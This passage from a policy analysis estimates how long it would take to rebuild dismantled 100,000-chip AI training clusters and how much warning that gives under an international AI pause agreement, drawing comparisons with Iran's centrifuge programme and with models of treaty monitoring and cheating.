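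In the easier case, the racks went into storage whole and the cables between switches stayed in place. Technicians spend 16 person-hours on each rack and five minutes plugging in each of the 112,500 server cables. They repair 10% of the servers, at four hours each. In the harder case, the owner also had to take the servers out of the racks and remove every network cable and switch. Putting a server back takes two person-hours, and laying and connecting a cable takes ten minutes, including its share of the work on the switches. The repair rate rises to 35%, based on the share of Imbue's servers that had loose internal cables plus the share that wouldn't start.

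One published test allows a rough check of these assumed labour times. Principled Technologies' *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (2026), which Dell commissioned, found that a Dell technician set up a small factory-assembled system in about six hours on site, while engineers who assembled the same system themselves took about 32. The 16 hours assumed for a large water-cooled rack is probably generous.

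| | Whole racks stored, cables in place | Servers and cables removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks and connecting power and water | 25,000 person-hours | 25,000 person-hours |
| Returning servers to racks | None | 25,000 person-hours |
| Connecting the network | 9,400 person-hours | 50,000 person-hours |
| Repairing servers | 5,000 person-hours | 17,500 person-hours |
| Testing the whole cluster (assumed) | 7 days | 30 days |
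| **Total with 300 technicians** | **20 days** | **69 days** |
| **Total with 100 technicians** | **46 days** | **148 days** |

The totals assume that each technician works ten hours a day.

Moving the racks takes eight of the 20 days in the low estimate, more than any other job. That estimate is probably close to the fastest possible, since it requires an average of almost 80 racks a day, and the only evidence that anyone has matched that rate is the most favourable reading of Colossus's 19 days.

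The network is the main reason the high estimate reaches 148 days. Laying and connecting cables takes 50 days, and most of the 30 days of testing would be spent finding bad links and servers that slow down the rest. The total is almost the same as Epoch AI's 150 days, but this is partly a coincidence, since Epoch AI's figure also includes fitting out the building.

Adding technicians greatly speeds up the physical work, which they can do in all four halls at once, but it speeds up testing less. In the harder case, tripling the crew cuts the physical work from 118 days to 39, but testing still takes 30 days. If testing took two months instead, even the larger crew would need more than three months in total.

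A company could also save time by building a weaker network. In Meta's design for 100,000 chips, the links between large groups of racks can carry only about a third of the traffic that the groups could generate. A company that cut the links between groups to a third would have about a fifth fewer cables to connect.

### If equipment is missing

If the owner had to give up some of the equipment, delivery of replacements could take longer than everything else. Workers could reinstall the racks while they waited.

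Suppose new switches and cables for the network take three months to arrive in a good case and six in a bad one. The cluster would be ready in just under four months in the good case, with the larger crew and a week of testing, and in eight and a half months in the bad case, with the smaller crew and a month of testing. The delivery times are guesses. A company with a friendly supplier might get the parts sooner, while export controls or a watchful government could delay them much longer.

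Missing power or cooling equipment would probably cause a longer delay. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe electricity as a bigger bottleneck than chip supply. Meta starts planning power for new chips 6 to 12 months before they are generally available. Its cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips is in a 150-megawatt data centre, so 100,000 of the same chips would need about 180 megawatts.

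New sites give a rough idea of how long it takes to build that much power and cooling. xAI took about six months to reach 200 megawatts at Colossus 2, while large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

| Missing equipment | Fast rebuild | Slow rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 weeks | 5 months |
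| All switches and network cables | 4 months | 8.5 months |
| All power or cooling plant | 6 months | 15 months |

The last row probably overstates the delay, because those projects also included constructing buildings. Companies have also worked without some of the usual facilities. Some of Meta's older data centres had no water cooling for the chips, so Meta placed four racks of air-assisted cooling equipment beside every two racks of GB200s. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would need over 5,500 cooling racks, which would take up a lot of floor space. For Prometheus, Meta used weatherproof tents as well as ordinary buildings.

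At the main Natanz plant, the 2015 deal let Iran leave its electrical cables and control cabinets in place. A similar provision in an AI agreement would leave in place the equipment that takes longest to replace.

### Comparison with a cascade

| Part of a cascade | Nearest part of an AI cluster | Difference in reinstalling it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Server with eight chips | A centrifuge needs a vacuum and can destroy itself while speeding up. A server has neither problem, and a technician can test it alone in a few hours. |
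| Pipes and valves | Cables and switches | Pipes have to be airtight and clean inside. Cables are easier to connect, but there are far more of them, and some faults appear only under load. |
| Frequency inverters | Power units in the racks | Both are standard electrical work once the main supply is in place. |
| Feed and withdrawal stations | Storage servers | Stored data is easy to copy, while uranium hexafluoride needs heated and cooled equipment. |
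| Passivation | Burn-in testing | Both can take weeks, but crews can use the time to install other equipment. |

The 12,500 servers in this example are close in number to the about 13,500 centrifuges that Iran put into Hall B. At Iran's fastest recorded pace of 42 machines a day, reinstalling 12,500 machines would take about ten months. Servers can be reinstalled much faster, mainly because workers can wheel in a rack of eight at once, whereas Iran's technicians had to mount each centrifuge separately.

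But a centrifuge plant becomes useful sooner than an AI cluster during rebuilding. Each cascade can enrich uranium by itself, so Iran could use the first ones while it was still installing others. A large training run normally needs thousands of chips to work in step, and one failure can stop them all. A company could still start smaller runs early, as Imbue did when it trained on 100 to 200 of its 511 servers while repairing the network.

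Newer software is making large training runs more like parallel cascades. Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its group stops, and the group rejoins the others once it has recovered. At about 100,000 chips, the method raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. In principle, a company could use the same method to start a run in the first finished hall and add the others as they became ready.

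## How much delay dismantling AI clusters would buy

Dismantling a cluster of 100,000 chips and storing it beside its old hall would probably delay a forbidden training run by ten days to two and a half months. This is about half the rebuild time, because the owner could start training on the first racks while workers reinstalled the rest. If the run had to wait for the whole cluster, the delay would be three weeks to five months. Destroying the chips could delay the run by years, but only if an agreement also controlled the factories that make new ones.

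### From rebuild time to delay

No published source gives a formula for this delay, so the one below is new. It assumes that the cluster's capacity returns at a steady rate during the rebuild and that the training run can use each group of chips as soon as that group works.

Suppose the rebuild takes R months and the training run would take T months on the full cluster. After t months of rebuilding, a fraction t/R of the chips is working, and the violator has done as much training as the full cluster would do in t²/(2R) months. By the end of the rebuild, this comes to R/2 months.

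If the run needs at least that much (T ≥ R/2), the violator does the rest at full speed and finishes at:

R + (T − R/2) = T + R/2

If the run needs less, it ends before the rebuild does. Setting t²/(2R) equal to T gives a finish at:

√(2RT)

Suppose a training run takes time T on an intact cluster, and a violator needs time R to reinstall a dismantled cluster's chips at a steady rate. If the violator trains on the chips as they are reinstalled, dismantling delays the run by R/2 if the run is still unfinished when the last chip is back, and by √(2RT) − T if it finishes sooner. If training can't start until every chip is back, the delay is R.

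If the rebuild takes four months, a three-month run finishes after five months, a delay of two months. A one-month run finishes after about 2.8 months, a delay of about 1.8 months. The table also gives the delays for the fastest, middle and slowest rebuilds estimated for a cluster with no missing parts.

| Rebuild time | Delay to a one-month run | Delay to a three-month run | Delay if training must wait for the whole cluster |
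|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.3 months | 0.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 69 days | 1.1 months | 1.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 4 months | 1.8 months | 2.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 148 days | 2.1 months | 2.4 months | 4.9 months |

Any period in which no capacity returns adds its full length to the delay. If a company has to wait three months for new switches and then brings its chips back evenly over one month, dismantling delays a three-month run by three and a half months. If the switches take six months to arrive, the slow case guessed earlier, the delay is six and a half months. Taking away something that every chip depends on therefore adds more delay than making workers reinstall many separate racks.

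The delay also depends on the size of the forbidden training run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. If rebuilding the cluster took four months, a violator could in principle pass the limit on about the fifth day, using the first few thousand chips reinstalled, so storing the chips would do almost nothing to prevent that violation.

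A three-month run on the full cluster would use nearly 800 times the limit, and storing the cluster would delay that run by months. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, partly to leave room for better algorithms. The more important question is how long storage would delay a dangerous model, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to train one.

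### What a few months are worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

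At that rate, two months of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 1.5, enough to go from 18-hour tasks to 27-hour ones. Five months multiplies it by 2.6. Two months is a bit under a third of the United States' lead over China, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts at around seven months.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend mainly describes tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR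 asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

Progress might not continue at this rate during a halt, because METR measured it while companies were buying more chips, training larger models and doing research freely. AI models were also doing part of that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they speed up the company's work. Newsroom America reports that it found a possible doubling of the pace, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A halt that removed the chips would also remove much of this help.

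Progress might also continue during a halt, since, as Finke points out, a cap on training compute leaves developers free to improve their data and algorithms. A violator might even advance faster than the old trend for a while by trying ideas that had accumulated during the halt. The 3.6-month figure is therefore a better estimate of what one country loses by pausing alone than of what a violator would gain after a general halt.

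### Whether stored clusters would return in months

Iran's record suggests that dismantling AI clusters and storing the equipment might not buy much delay. A government could reinstall the equipment in months, build on whatever the agreement had let it keep, and later replace the old equipment with something better. Other governments would get a warning but might not act on it. Each of these points needs checking separately, because AI clusters resemble centrifuge plants in only some of these respects.

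Iran reinstalled its advanced centrifuges within weeks or months, which supports the claim about speed reasonably well. A complete reinstallation remains untested, however, because Iran left nearly all its IR-1s in storage.

The estimate of three weeks to five months is based on setting up new AI clusters, not reinstalling stored ones, and inspectors might require the owner to take servers apart more thoroughly than the estimate assumes. Still, reinstalling a cluster is simpler than rebuilding a centrifuge cascade, so an estimate of months is more reliable for AI than it was for Iran in 2015.

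### Model weights as the enriched stock

Iran's stock of enriched uranium shortened its breakout time more than its stored centrifuges did. The nearest AI equivalent of that uranium is a trained model's weights (the numbers a training run produces), together with the methods and data used to train it. A violator could continue training an existing model instead of starting from nothing.

Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly 60% of the work needed for a bomb. If a saved model represented the same share of the work needed to train a forbidden model, a three-month training run would shrink to 1.2 months. With a four-month rebuild, the violator would finish in 3.1 months instead of five. Dismantling would still add 1.9 months, almost as much as before, but other governments would have much less time in total. The 60% figure is only an illustration taken from uranium, since nobody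 has measured a comparable share for AI models.

Removing the existing stock would be harder under an AI agreement than it was in Iran. Iran got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium under the deal, and inspectors could weigh what remained. Model weights are files, so a company could delete them in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and no inspection could rule that out.

The weights of many AI models are already public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the proposed limit by mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using the openly released ones. Their draft instead caps further training of existing models at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP.

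Weights, unlike uranium, can also help develop more capable AI. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but that judgment looks out of date given METR's assessment of Anthropic. A government that kept today's models running during a halt would keep something like a research staff along with its stock of weights. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

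### Newer chips and better algorithms

By 2025 about nine in ten of Iran's advanced centrifuges were new, and the IR-1s in Hall B mattered little. Stored AI chips could also come to matter little. If the world's computing capacity doubled every six months, as in one model of a pause, the chips in storage at the start would provide at most a sixteenth of it two years later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for only a few years.

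Enrichment has no close equivalent to better algorithms, because a better centrifuge has to be built, while a better training method works on chips the violator already has. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a training run that would take three months at the start of a halt, and keeps the rebuild time at four months throughout.

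| Years of algorithmic progress since the halt began | Length of the run on the full cluster | Time from starting the rebuild to a finished model | Delay due to dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 5.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 2.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 | 10 days | 1.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 3 | 3 days | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |

Dismantling accounts for a growing share of the total warning time, but that total falls by more than four fifths in three years. An agreement that put chips in storage without restricting research would therefore lose most of its warning time even if nobody touched the stored chips.

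For this reason the draft agreement also bans research that would make training more efficient, including training methods that work across scattered sites. This ban is much harder to verify than a count of racks. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical. The Iran deal was looser, letting Iran keep testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges, including the IR-6, which it later installed at Fordow.

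### Undeclared chips

An AI equivalent of a secret enrichment plant would be a cluster that inspectors didn't know about. Under the draft agreement, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. They would also have to supply a register of the chips and their network equipment, with serial numbers where possible. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

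A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would help only a little in a dash. Rebuilding with the 100,000 chips in storage and then completing a three-month run would take five months, and adding the hidden cluster would shorten that to about four and a half. The hidden cluster would be more useful for slow, secret work. On its own, it would take 30 months to complete the same run, or ten if algorithms had already become three times as efficient.

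Several groups have studied how to find such sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including thermal imaging, customs records and monitoring of electricity use. It also suggests ways to evade many of them, such as putting a data centre underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate layers of checks. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. The layers that rely on security features in chips, or on devices attached to chips, need substantial research before they would be hard to evade.

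*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives some reason for optimism. The strongest inspection systems that governments widely adopted had no known major failures. But an older IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up early a limited inspection system that governments could strengthen quickly.

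Inspectors could check an owner's count of AI chips against the sales records of the few companies that supply most of them, whereas in Iran they had to start from Iran's own list of its rotors. The draft agreement also counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner could not hide a chip by reporting it as broken.

### Acting on the warning

Even an immediate and certain warning is useful only if governments respond before the training run ends. This deadline is stricter for AI than for uranium because a country with enough weapon-grade uranium still has to build a bomb, which probably takes months, while the owner of a finished model can copy and use it at once.

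The Iran deal's dispute procedure took 65 days without extensions, slightly longer than the two months that a four-month rebuild adds to a three-month run. The draft AI agreement is meant to be faster. It would give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and would require it to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them.

That decision could be the weak point because it requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Iran deal was better in this respect because a single permanent member of the Security Council could restore the UN sanctions.

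The draft allows a country to act alone, as a last resort, by sabotaging, seizing or bombing AI hardware, and the council would review its actions afterwards. Either power seems unlikely to accept such a review calmly after an attack on its data centres. Keeping chips in a few known places would at least make them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues hope this would deter violations.

A violator could also copy Iran's gradual approach, taking some racks out of storage to meet demand for permitted AI services, and then more. No single step might seem serious enough to justify a crisis. The best protection is probably to agree in advance on what happens when the first rack leaves storage without permission.

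Dismantling clusters would also slow the countries that respond. Finke recommends letting members withdraw from the agreement on four months' notice, so that if a country outside it starts building a large data centre, they can be free to train again before it is ready. The fastest such project so far took about four months. But Finke assumes that the members' own clusters are intact. If the clusters were in storage, and members could not start rebuilding until the notice ran out, they might need nine months. If clusters were stored, the agreement would have to let members rebuild during the notice period or make that period much shorter.

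### Destroying chips or limiting production

Scher and colleagues considered including chip destruction in their draft. They agree that it would lengthen breakout time, because a violator would first have to learn to make chips, "a lengthy and conspicuous process". If governments also dismantled the chip factories and their suppliers, they think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

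They still chose monitoring because they think inspectors could track chips and check how companies use them, so a longer breakout time isn't "clearly worth the cost" of giving up every service that runs on AI chips. The same reasoning counts against storage, which would also mean giving up those services and would add only weeks or months. But this reasoning assumes that inspectors keep their access. In Iran they lost much of it within about five years, and once access is lost, the only protection left is the time it takes to reinstall the equipment.

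Storage makes more sense for clusters that would be switched off anyway. The draft requires owners to power down chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Storing those chips would not cause any further loss of services, and rebuilding the example cluster would take its owner 40,000 to 120,000 hours of labour.

Another option is to remove only the fast network. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. A company could therefore keep serving customers over slow connections. If the fast switches and cables were sent abroad, restarting training could take several months, longer than if whole racks were stored on site. A new method of training over slow links would eliminate this delay, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

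Destroying chips while factories keep working would achieve little. In May 2025, the large cloud companies were installing NVIDIA chips so fast that a violator able to obtain all of those chips could replace a 100,000-chip cluster in ten days.

The comparison with Iran is most encouraging on production. Iran made its own centrifuges and could move its workshops under mountains. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the great majority of AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of their most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The draft would let its council cap yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout.

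This advantage is smaller against the countries that matter most, because China is developing its own supply chain and the United States has great influence over the existing one. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join an agreement, build up chip factories and then leave, so their draft controls sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips.

### A response window that shrinks

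The time available to respond can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI models but continue to acquire chips. Either can break the pause in secret, and the other then has a limited time to discover this and restart its own programme.

In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month. It slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

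Growth in computing capacity shortens the catch-up time. Gan assumes that each country's capacity doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of that capacity. Under these assumptions, a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries is the same in each case.

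Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 in an open race, which is also what follows if it is caught. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

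2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits m to 0.0556, or one exposure every 18 months on average. The window w must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, after which the agreement no longer holds.

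If both countries also carry out the same verified amount of safety research, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the extra safety research, extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended. If the cost of monitoring doubles, the agreement never holds.

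Gan calls the payoffs illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. The example also assumes that the leader has a fixed 12-month window in which to cheat, and that a country can restart as soon as it discovers a violation. When Gan replaces the example's risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart isn't credible.

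The more similar the rivals are, the less time the follower needs to catch up. If the follower has the same six-month lag but as much computing as the leader, it is only 4.4 months from catching up when the pause begins. At the example's monitoring cost, the two countries could not start such an agreement.

Deterrence here is also weaker than prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time, but it would gain nothing on average because the penalty for being caught is so large. That would hardly reassure a government that thought one success could be catastrophic.

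Gan does not model dismantled clusters, but the equations can be used to estimate the effect of storing them. With a restart delay of one month, the agreement ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and with a delay of two months it ends at month 10.9. If both countries had to rebuild, the violator would lose time too, and equal delays would cancel out. Storage would help mainly by making cheating easier to detect, since removing thousands of racks from a monitored hall is much more conspicuous than changing what running chips do. Easier detection makes the agreement last considerably longer in Gan's example.

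In the model, the window shrinks only because computing capacity grows, so a cap on chip production would address the problem more directly than storing old clusters. Storage would barely slow that growth while factories continued to supply new chips. If capacity doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would end in month 10.9, and if it did not grow at all, the window would stay the same length.
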